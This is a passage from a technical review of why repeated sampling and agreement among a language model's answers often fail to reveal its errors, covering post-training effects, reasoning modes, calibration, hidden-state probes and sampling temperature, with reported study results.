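The relationship holds only between models. Individual models did not make noticeably more mistakes with the medical concepts they applied most consistently. The evidence comes from differences among just ten models, so the result is only moderately significant once the analysis accounts for this (p = 0.036). The relationship also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their twelve tests, the one on right answers with incomplete explanations.

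This comparison doesn't show that consistency causes medical mistakes, because a model that tends to approve whatever it is shown would look consistent on many of the tests and might also accept a bad clinical answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. Their result is still a reason against choosing a medical model because it agrees with its own earlier work.

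### Falsehoods in the training text

Researchers have used controlled comparisons to test whether post-training and reasoning cause repeated errors. Common falsehoods in the training text may also cause them, but this is still an inference.

A model learns to predict text, so if most texts that answer a question repeat the same falsehood, the model will probably learn to repeat it too. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions may explain some self-consistent errors, and Ding lists shared misconceptions among the possible explanations, but neither tested this. A proper test would vary how often a falsehood appears in the training text and measure how often the trained model repeats it.

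Falsehoods in the training text probably don't fully explain these errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined five models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. Before post-training, each model gave only 38 to 104 such answers. The models had already learned from most of the training text by then, so any falsehoods in it had seldom made them nearly certain of a wrong answer.

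After post-training, near-certain errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, where a widely repeated falsehood is less likely to exist. Huang and colleagues cite, for example, the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which is by John le Carré. That error looks more like the result of a strong association between Fleming and spy novels than of a popular misconception.

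The training text may still determine which wrong answer the model gives most often, while post-training determines how reliably the model repeats it. If a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time, fifteen samples will all repeat it only 3.5% of the time. If post-training raises that probability to 99%, all fifteen will repeat it 86% of the time, although the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

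### How post-training makes errors repeat

After post-training, the five models each gave between 560 and 2,061 near-certain wrong answers, 10 to 35 times as many as before. They also gave more near-certain right answers, so part of the change is a general rise in confidence. But wrong answers increased faster, from 3–4% of each model's near-certain answers to 11–26%.

Huang and colleagues then drew ten samples for each near-certain error. For 68.4% of these errors, the post-trained models repeated the same invented name all ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 afterwards, which is barely better than guessing.

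They followed Tülu 3, an openly documented version of Llama-3.1-8B, through its training stages to see which part of post-training was responsible. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on example answers. *Preference optimisation* makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* strengthens whatever led to answers that an automatic checker accepts.

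| After this stage | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text only | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% |

This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. The answers were about equally short at every stage, so length can't explain the trend.

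Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for preference optimisation. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The training minimises

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and β is a positive constant. This quantity keeps falling as Δ grows, so there is no point at which the gap is large enough. The pressure to widen it remains even if the model knows nothing about the subject of either answer.

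They tested this explanation by training the same Mistral model on the same preference data with and without a limit on the gap. Without the limit, as in the standard method, near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. With the limit, they fell slightly, from 1,591 to 1,559. The standard method also lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8%, but this raised total errors by only about 7%, compared with 48% for near-certain errors. This is the most direct evidence that the training method affects how confident wrong answers become.

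The exact size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The tables disagree on some counts, with one listing 38 near-certain errors for the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B and another listing 63. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to the changed weights rather than the chat format in which people usually question assistants, but their figures don't support this for every model. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. Even without it, near-certain errors were at least four times as common as before post-training, so the changed weights clearly matter too.

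Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, studied how reinforcement learning affects the path a model takes to an answer. They compared models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions with the same models after reinforcement learning. They found points where about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems took different approaches, and measured how evenly each model divided its preference between two possible next steps.

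After reinforcement learning, the models' preferences were more lopsided, even between steps that differed in mathematical approach and not just in wording. Sampling confirmed this, since the models tried fewer distinct approaches in the same number of attempts. But they also became better at recovering from distracting steps.

Saha and colleagues show that reinforcement learning narrows a model's choice among good approaches. Self-consistency works best when a model reaches its answer by different routes, so this narrowing should make agreement less informative. But their test was built only from correct solutions, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers coincide.

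### Switching reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the wrong answers directly. Models that reason at length usually also differ from other models in size and training, so the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a setting switches their reasoning mode on or off without changing the weights. Bahuguna had tried a similar comparison with a hosted model, but the provider ignored the setting.

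Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per problem in each mode at temperature 0.6. The models still wrote out some working with reasoning off, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. Overall, the reasoning mode used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

The main measure is the probability that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this probability is

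Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For example, if three of five wrong samples answer 26 and the other two answer 14, the result is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. Althoubi averaged this value over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

The table shows this average and the share of "doubtful" problems, on which at most three of the eight samples were right. Althoubi calls these the "danger zone" because a vote on them can easily pick a wrong answer. AMC is another American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects.

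| Benchmark and model | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Doubtful problems, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
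| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, with a median increase of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, all ten comparisons would show an increase about once in a thousand times. This estimate assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not fully independent because they involve only two sets of weights. Taken individually, four of the ten increases could be due to chance.

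A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so the problems it still gets wrong may be unusually misleading. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems to use. The other nine all showed an increase, with a median of 0.124, so the choice of problems can't explain most of the effect.

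Reasoning may cause this by removing other errors rather than by pushing samples towards a shared one. Suppose that, without reasoning, three of eight samples are right, three wrongly answer 26, and two make different slips. Two wrong answers picked at random then match with probability 0.3. If reasoning corrects both slips and changes nothing else, the probability rises to 1, although no more samples answer 26 than before. Althoubi's measure can't distinguish this from a real increase in the shared error. Removing other errors would fit the pattern that Tan and colleagues found in larger models, which made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

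### Why voting gains about as much either way

If wrong answers coincide more often, voting should correct fewer of them. On MATH-500, voting removed about the same share of errors with reasoning on as with it off. For Qwen3-8B, voting over eight samples removed 32% of errors with reasoning off and 31% with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the shares were 30% and 29%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with reasoning off and by only 1.6 points with it on, but it also had fewer errors to correct with reasoning on, when a single sample was wrong 5.2% of the time rather than 15.6%.

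The shares are similar because reasoning has two opposing effects on voting. On doubtful problems with at least one right sample, the right answer won the vote less often with reasoning on. Across all five benchmarks, its win rate fell from 13.0% to 6.7% for the 8B model and from 20.1% to 14.9% for the 32B model. These rates come from few problems, and Althoubi treats them only as supporting evidence.

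Reasoning also shrank the set of doubtful problems, from an average of 36.9% of all problems to 13.6%. On MATH-500, the set shrank by a slightly larger factor than the number of single-sample errors did (3.4 versus 3.0 for the 8B model). A larger share of the remaining errors were therefore occasional mistakes on problems the model usually got right, and voting corrects nearly all of those. This roughly made up for the lower success rate on doubtful problems.

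The balance does not always hold. Althoubi also compared four reasoning models with four others, counting the two Qwen3 modes as separate models. On MATH-500, voting removed 25% of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks together, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others', so reasoning did not make voting less useful there.

Reasoning may do clearer harm when people use agreement to decide which answers to trust. On those four benchmarks, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.89 to 0.83 for Qwen3-32B when reasoning was turned on. The difference is less reliable within individual benchmarks, since agreement worked better with reasoning off on only three of the five.

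## Why can samples not reveal ignorance that the model does not represent?

Repeated sampling can reveal a model's uncertainty only if that uncertainty shows up in the answer distribution, which is how likely the model is to give each possible answer. If one model gives a false answer 99% of the time and another gives the right answer 99% of the time, their samples agree equally often, and drawing more samples won't distinguish the two.

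### What samples can carry

The argument has four steps.

1. With the prompt and the sampling settings fixed, the model's weights determine the answer distribution.
2. The software produces each sample from that distribution and some random numbers, which have no connection with the subject of the question.
3. Someone who already had the whole distribution could produce equally good samples herself by rolling dice. The model's own samples would therefore tell her nothing more about the right answer.
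4. An unlimited number of samples would reveal the distribution exactly, but nothing beyond it.

Samples can still be good evidence, because training usually makes right answers more probable than wrong ones. But the samples, including any reasoning in them, can't be better evidence than the distribution they come from. A reader may spot a mistake in that reasoning, but she does so using her own knowledge.

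As samples accumulate, any score calculated from them alone approaches a number that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. This applies to the agreement rate, to semantic entropy (the spread of the answers after grouping by meaning) and to any more complex formula. Two questions with the same distribution get the same score, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.

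*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proves that any distribution over K possible answers is compatible with both no ignorance and a great deal of it. The real answers might occur in exactly those proportions, leaving the model nothing to learn. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, which is at most 1/K. With four options, the model would then be right at most a quarter of the time. Since the distribution is the same in both cases, no calculation based on it can show which case applies.

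### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* lies in the question or the world, such as the outcome of a fair coin flip. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle it. (It means "head".)

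Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this depends on which data. His counterexample works like a machine with two buttons. One shows 0 or 1 at random on every press. The other always shows the same digit, but nobody knows which. Uncertainty about that digit is epistemic, and a single press of the second button would remove it, but no number of presses of the random button would reduce it.

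Tomov and colleagues measure both kinds of uncertainty with one equation. If p* gives the true proportions of the answers and p is the model's answer distribution, then

−Σ p* ln p = −Σ p* ln p* + Σ p* ln(p*/p).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is aleatoric and depends only on the world. The second is epistemic and measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has a single right answer, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is −ln p(right answer).

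The table applies this to two pairs of cases that sampling can't distinguish. In the first pair, a model predicts a coin flip. One coin is fair, and the model has learned this. The other lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model has no information about which. In the second pair, the model gives the same answer 99% of the time, but the answer is true in one case and a well-learned falsehood in the other.

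| Case | Answer distribution | Semantic entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Known fact | 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Learned falsehood | 99/1 | 0.06 | at least 4.6 |

Ten samples all agree about 90% of the time for both the fact and the falsehood. Semantic entropy also ranks the cases badly, because it is far higher for the fair coin, about which the model has nothing to learn, than for the falsehood.

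### What calibration restores

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If a calibrated model gives answers with a probability of 99%, as in the table, about one in a hundred will be false. Calibration therefore limits how common such errors are, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains this by how a model groups its inputs. A calibrated model may group many different questions together and give them all the same probability, as long as that probability matches the average over the group. For example, a coin-flip predictor could assign heads a 50% probability because every coin is fair, or because half the coins favour heads, half favour tails, and it can't distinguish them. It is calibrated in both cases.

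The average also depends on which questions the user asks. A model may be calibrated over a broad set of trivia questions and still give mostly wrong answers to someone who asks only about one obscure drug.

Some models come close to this kind of calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to four sets of questions from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They grouped the answers to each question by meaning and compared the share in the largest group with how often that group was right. The two matched well for base models, which are trained only to predict text, when the models answered in a word or a sentence.

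Suppose a model gives its main answer 70% of the time on some questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should remove this mismatch, because making those answers slightly less probable would improve the model's predictions of real text, and training tends to find improvements that are easy to learn. They have proved one step of this argument in full and weaker versions of the others.

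The argument requires that the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Long reasoning makes that hard, because the answer may depend on steps it hasn't generated yet. Training a model to follow instructions can also break the match between how often it gives an answer and how often that answer is right, because this training optimizes for goals other than predicting text. In the experiments, neither instruction-tuned models nor base models that reasoned step by step were reliably calibrated. Most people use instruction-tuned models and often let them reason, so 70% agreement among samples shouldn't be taken as a 70% chance of being right unless someone has compared agreement rates with accuracy on questions with known answers.

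Further training may repair some of this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model both for right answers and for samples that agree more when they are right. The rewards depend on known right answers, so the training adds information from outside the model. Even if this training made the model perfectly calibrated, the limit on what calibration can show would remain.

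### Seeing one real outcome first

If one real flip lands heads, a second head becomes more likely for the coin of unknown bias but not for the fair coin. A model that predicts pairs of outcomes can represent this difference, even though it gives any single flip of either coin a 50% chance of heads.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the point with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network predicts which of the two a random person will see, and gives each a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly split, or everyone may see the same animal and the network may have too little data to tell which. Two random people would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second, so a prediction for two people together distinguishes the cases.

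*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) states that when the order of a sequence doesn't matter, epistemic uncertainty about a hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, is equivalent to uncertainty about the outcomes nobody has observed yet. Predicting one outcome at a time does not separate this uncertainty from chance.

For the coin whose bias is 0.9 or 0.1, with both equally likely, the chance of heads on the first flip is

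0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If that flip lands heads, the probability that the bias is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of a second head is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Johnson and colleagues turn this change into a measure of ignorance. They multiply the probability of an outcome by how much that probability rises after the same outcome has occurred once:

V = p(heads) × [p(heads after one head) − p(heads)].

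For the coin of unknown bias, this gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. That equals the variance of the bias, 0.4², because the bias is either 0.4 above or 0.4 below its average of 0.5. For the fair coin, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

Johnson and colleagues train a model to make such predictions using pairs of real responses to the same input, such as labels that two people independently gave one image. The model sees one response while predicting the other. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. They tested the method on ambiguous images, synthetic text and a navigation task. On the images, it estimated the model's ignorance better than several existing methods.

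The method separates the two coins but does much less to separate the fact from the falsehood, because pairs of outcomes help to distinguish ignorance from chance, and neither question involves chance. If a question has a single right answer, two informed experts will always give the same one. Given that answer once, a calibrated model should assign probability 1 to getting it again, so the formula becomes p × (1 − p). With p = 0.99, that gives 0.0099 for both the fact and the falsehood, if the model treats the two questions alike.

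### Why the model's own samples can't replace the real outcome

Two samples from the model cannot replace two real flips. Ordinary samples are independent draws, so the second will be "heads" with probability 0.5 whatever the first was, and the formula gives zero for both coins. A real flip can reveal something about the bias because the bias helped to produce it, whereas the bias had no part in producing the model's samples.

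Putting the first sample into the prompt does change the next prediction. Johnson and colleagues use this change to measure a model's ignorance. They train the model on pairs of real expert responses, which teaches it how far one response should move its prediction of the other. They then present one of the model's own guesses as an expert's response and compute how much the next prediction moves. An ordinary language model has had no such training, so its prediction may move for other reasons.

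In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues nevertheless proposed iterative prompting, a method that feeds a language model's earlier answers back to it. Tomov and colleagues describe it as a test of how well the model withstands misleading information in its context. The method relies on the assumption that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it when another answer appears in the prompt, whereas a model that hasn't will be influenced by the other answer. Tomov and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and cite research on what models do when a prompt contradicts what they have learned. A model might copy an answer from the prompt even though it has learned a better one, or keep giving a false answer that it has firmly learned.

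The martingale property can be used to check whether a model reacts coherently to its own answers. It requires a forecaster's probability today to equal the average of what it will be tomorrow. For the coin of unknown bias, the chance of heads is 0.5 before the first flip. It rises to 0.82 after a head and falls to 0.18 after a tail, which average 0.5. A model that moved to 0.82 after its own "heads" but only to 0.30 after its own "tails" would drift towards heads, to an average of 0.56, without having received any evidence.

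Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such drift in *From Drift to Coherence* by having Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous text. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five ordinary samples in the prompt removed most of the early shift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it.

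They suggest that the list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own variability, which makes later predictions more stable. If so, the predictions settle on something that was already in the model. They also state that they are testing whether the model's predictions agree with each other, not whether they are true. A model that always answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia could pass this test perfectly, although the capital is Canberra.

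### When each question has one right answer

Semantic entropy has detected errors well in many tests, which may seem odd if sampling can't separate ignorance from chance. Tomov and colleagues explain that most of these tests use trivia and similar questions with a single right answer, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty for the detector to confuse with ignorance.

If samples are widely scattered on such questions, the model must be badly informed, because if no answer has a probability above 40%, then the right answer doesn't either.

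Agreement among samples gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model's average loss (the mean of −ln p(right answer) over all questions). Suppose a model gives one answer at least 90% of the time on half of all questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 10%, so the loss on that question is at least −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If the average loss is 0.23, such errors can occur on at most 10% of all questions, and so on at most 20% of the questions in that half. Agreement can therefore be informative without being conclusive. But nobody can calculate the average loss from samples alone, because that requires knowing the right answers.

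### When there are several right answers

Both guarantees fail if a question has more than one right answer. Several drugs are suitable for type 2 diabetes, so a well-informed model asked to name one may give different answers in different samples. Its semantic entropy will then be high even though every answer is good.

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues used about 3,000 questions with several acceptable answers, taken from two existing collections. They estimated the true proportions from how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the main words of the question. For "one princess in *Frozen*", this gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. In pairs of questions, they measured how often each method gave the higher score to the question on which the model's distribution was further from these proportions. Guessing scores 0.5, as with AUROC. These are the results for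 Llama-3.1-8B, with single-answer trivia questions for comparison.

| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal state | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on the trivia questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA* and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*. Iterative prompting did no better, although it was designed for ambiguous questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods gave higher uncertainty scores where the model was better informed.

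The size of the drop depends on what counts as ignorance. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never be wrong, but it would count as badly misinformed on this test because it would never say "Anna". Wikipedia's proportions are a reasonable guess at what a model should learn from its training text, but most users only want an acceptable answer.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a test that accepts any valid answer. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that asked for any of several valid answers, and one that lacked the detail needed to answer it. They scored how well 16 methods picked out bad answers from five models, on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting the bad ones first. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several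 valid answers. All 16 methods got worse, but most kept a good part of their value. Sampling therefore still helps find wrong answers to questions with several valid answers, though less than it does for single-answer questions.

The questions with missing details caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked what the user meant and often answered one reading with apparent confidence, so the samples could agree even though the question had no definite answer. On a mixture of these and the single-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.44. Goloburda and colleagues conclude that a model looks too uncertain when a question has several valid answers and too certain when the question is vague.

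### Do the raw scores hold more?

The strongest objection to the argument from the answer distribution is that the argument applies only to samples, not to the whole network. A model computes far more than appears in the text it produces, and some of that computation might distinguish a fact from a falsehood.

The *logits*, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities, may contain information about ignorance that samples cannot reveal. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores. If every token's score rose by 10, the probabilities would stay the same, and so would the samples. Two questions could therefore have identical answer distributions but very different logits.

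In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this level to measure confidence. They average the logits of the tokens in the sampled answers and treat low values as a warning. They tested the method on questions where all the samples had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was always zero and its AUROC was 0.50 by definition. With two models and two sets of questions, the logits reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than guessing but would still leave many errors undetected.

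This also doesn't prove that logits contain anything beyond the answer distribution. If five samples agree, the probability of their answer might be 0.8 or 0.999, and logits may only help to tell which, as many more samples would. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy, so the results don't show how much the discarded level contributes. Comparing the method with the exact probability of each answer would be more informative.

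They also say that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Under the definitions used here, this is wrong for questions with one right answer, because the variation between samples then comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Semantic entropy does miss ignorance that causes no variation.

### Do the hidden states hold more?

The evidence is stronger for *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a network computes between the prompt and the logits. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise wrong answers from these numbers.

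The classifier that Tan and colleagues tested on self-consistent errors was a probe of this kind. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 across four models and two sets of questions, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they trained a probe on one set and tested it on the other. The probes learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so a model could not use this method to find its own errors without outside help.

Hidden states can also contain knowledge that rarely appears in the samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a certain book, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. If the right answer wasn't among them, they added it. They then compared how often a probe and the model's probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

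On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Someone looking only at the samples would have concluded that the model lacked the fact. This knowledge is hard to use, because somebody has to supply the right answer before the probe can rank it. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the model's own samples, accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with the model's single most probable answer.

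Probes are much less useful when an error closely resembles a memory. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its output is true. For example, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. A model can use that association to complete a true sentence about where he studied or a false one about where he was born, and it may compute both in much the same way.

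To test this, they blocked the part of the network that carries information from the subject's name to the answer. If blocking it changed the model's predictions more than the average change for right answers, they classed the error as resting on a learned association. About 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors met this test. Such errors made up 14% of all answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the most obscure ones.

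Probes detected Llama's errors based on learned associations with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for its other errors. The probability of the answer detected the association-based errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. The scores for these errors are lower than in Tan and colleagues' test, possibly because the questions and the way of selecting errors differed. A model can repeat an answer for reasons other than a strong association with the subject, so the selection method may matter.

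Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. It declined 82% of new questions of the kind it was trained on when the errors did not involve a strong association, but only 33% when they rested on learned associations.

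## What does a higher temperature add, and what can it not add?

A higher temperature makes a model's samples differ more. This can produce right answers that rarely appear at lower temperatures, but it gives the model no new information about the question and doesn't show which answer is right.

### The formula

At temperature T, the software divides every token's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each token's ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

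p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T).

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the power in the formula is ½, so we take the square roots of these probabilities, which are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each square root by their total of 1.600 gives the first row of the table.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
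|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. As T grows, the three tokens' probabilities approach one third each, but their order stays the same. So if the answer is a single token and the right one ranks second, a vote over enough samples returns the wrong answer at every temperature.

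### Answers that take several steps

When an answer takes several steps, sampling can favour a different answer from the one the model reaches by always taking the likelier step. Suppose a model starts its reasoning in one of two ways:

- Path A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to answer 1 with a probability of 0.55.
- Path B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to answer 1 with a probability of 0.30.

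Otherwise, the model gives answer 2. Always taking the likelier step leads to path A and then to answer 1. But the total probability of answer 1 is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45,

so answer 2 has 55% and wins a vote over many samples.

Temperature can therefore change which answer wins, even though it never changes how the tokens rank by probability at any one step. In this example, applying the formula at both steps puts answer 1 ahead below a temperature of about 0.36 and answer 2 ahead above it. Raising the temperature past that point corrects the vote if answer 2 is right and makes it wrong if answer 1 is right. Such switches seem to be rare over the range people commonly use, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that only 2.9% of majority answers changed between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

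### Disagreement depends on the setting

If the three tokens in the table are complete answers with different meanings, their semantic entropy is 0.35 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 1.02 at 2, even though the model and the question are the same. Entropy scores and agreement rates therefore depend on the temperature, and a threshold that works at one temperature may not work at another.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on forecasting questions lowered the agreement rate from 66% to 30% and raised the average number of distinct answers per question from 1.86 to 3.50. Most of the drop in agreement occurred at temperatures up to about 1.6, where the accuracy of a single sample stayed within about a percentage point of 37% and the confidence that the model stated in words stayed near 50%.

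Studies also differ on which temperature is best for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC for semantic entropy on trivia questions at 0.5. They explain this as a trade-off, since samples at higher temperatures cover more of the possible meanings but are less accurate. For models that also take images, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that most detectors did best near 1. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy's detection score rose from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.77 at 1.4, the highest setting in the comparison. A ranking of detectors at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

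*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) uses changes in entropy along a chain of reasoning to predict whether the chain is right. The accuracy gap between the chains the method favoured and the rest was 23.1 points at a temperature of 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0, with no steady trend. These results only weakly support the paper's explanation for them, a common one, that low temperatures hide uncertainty and high temperatures add noise unrelated to it.

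The extra disagreement at a higher temperature doesn't help separate a fact from a learned falsehood if the model gives both with the same probability. Suppose each is a one-token answer with a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1, and a single alternative has the other 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the main answer falls to 0.91, and the chance that ten samples all agree falls from 90% to 38%, for both the fact and the falsehood. Sampling at several temperatures doesn't avoid this limit, because the exact probabilities of the model's texts at one temperature determine their probabilities at all the others.

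Choosing the temperature well can still make agreement easier to interpret. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that fitting the temperature improved calibration and made semantic entropy better at detecting errors. Fitting requires questions with known answers, so the improvement comes partly from outside the model. Fitting may also fail for very confident models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found nearly all the probability on a single answer token in its tests. It argues that a new temperature could not fix this because the differences between such extreme scores are mostly noise, but it did not test other temperatures.

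### Temperature and accuracy

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They found no significant change in average accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. When they raised the temperature further for GPT-3.5, its text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at a temperature of about 1.6.

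Average accuracy stayed about the same across temperatures, but accuracy on individual questions changed. On two of the ten exams, it differed significantly between temperature 0, where the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question, and the higher settings, where its answers varied. The likely reason is that a higher temperature takes probability away from the top answer, which lowers accuracy where that answer is right and raises it where that answer is wrong.

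Renze and Guven recommend a temperature of 0 for solving problems because it makes results reproducible without reducing accuracy. That advice suits someone who wants one answer, but it makes repeated sampling pointless because the samples are nearly identical, although some variation can remain. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), five runs of a Llama agent at temperature 0 took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, whereas Claude and Gemini took essentially one.

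Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for the temperature that works best when a model is sampled many times. They tested 13 models on each of two tasks, with 128 samples per problem. On MATH problems, they took a majority vote. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they measured coverage, counting a problem as solved if any sample passed the unit tests. The table shows how far accuracy fell, on average, below its level at each model's best temperature.

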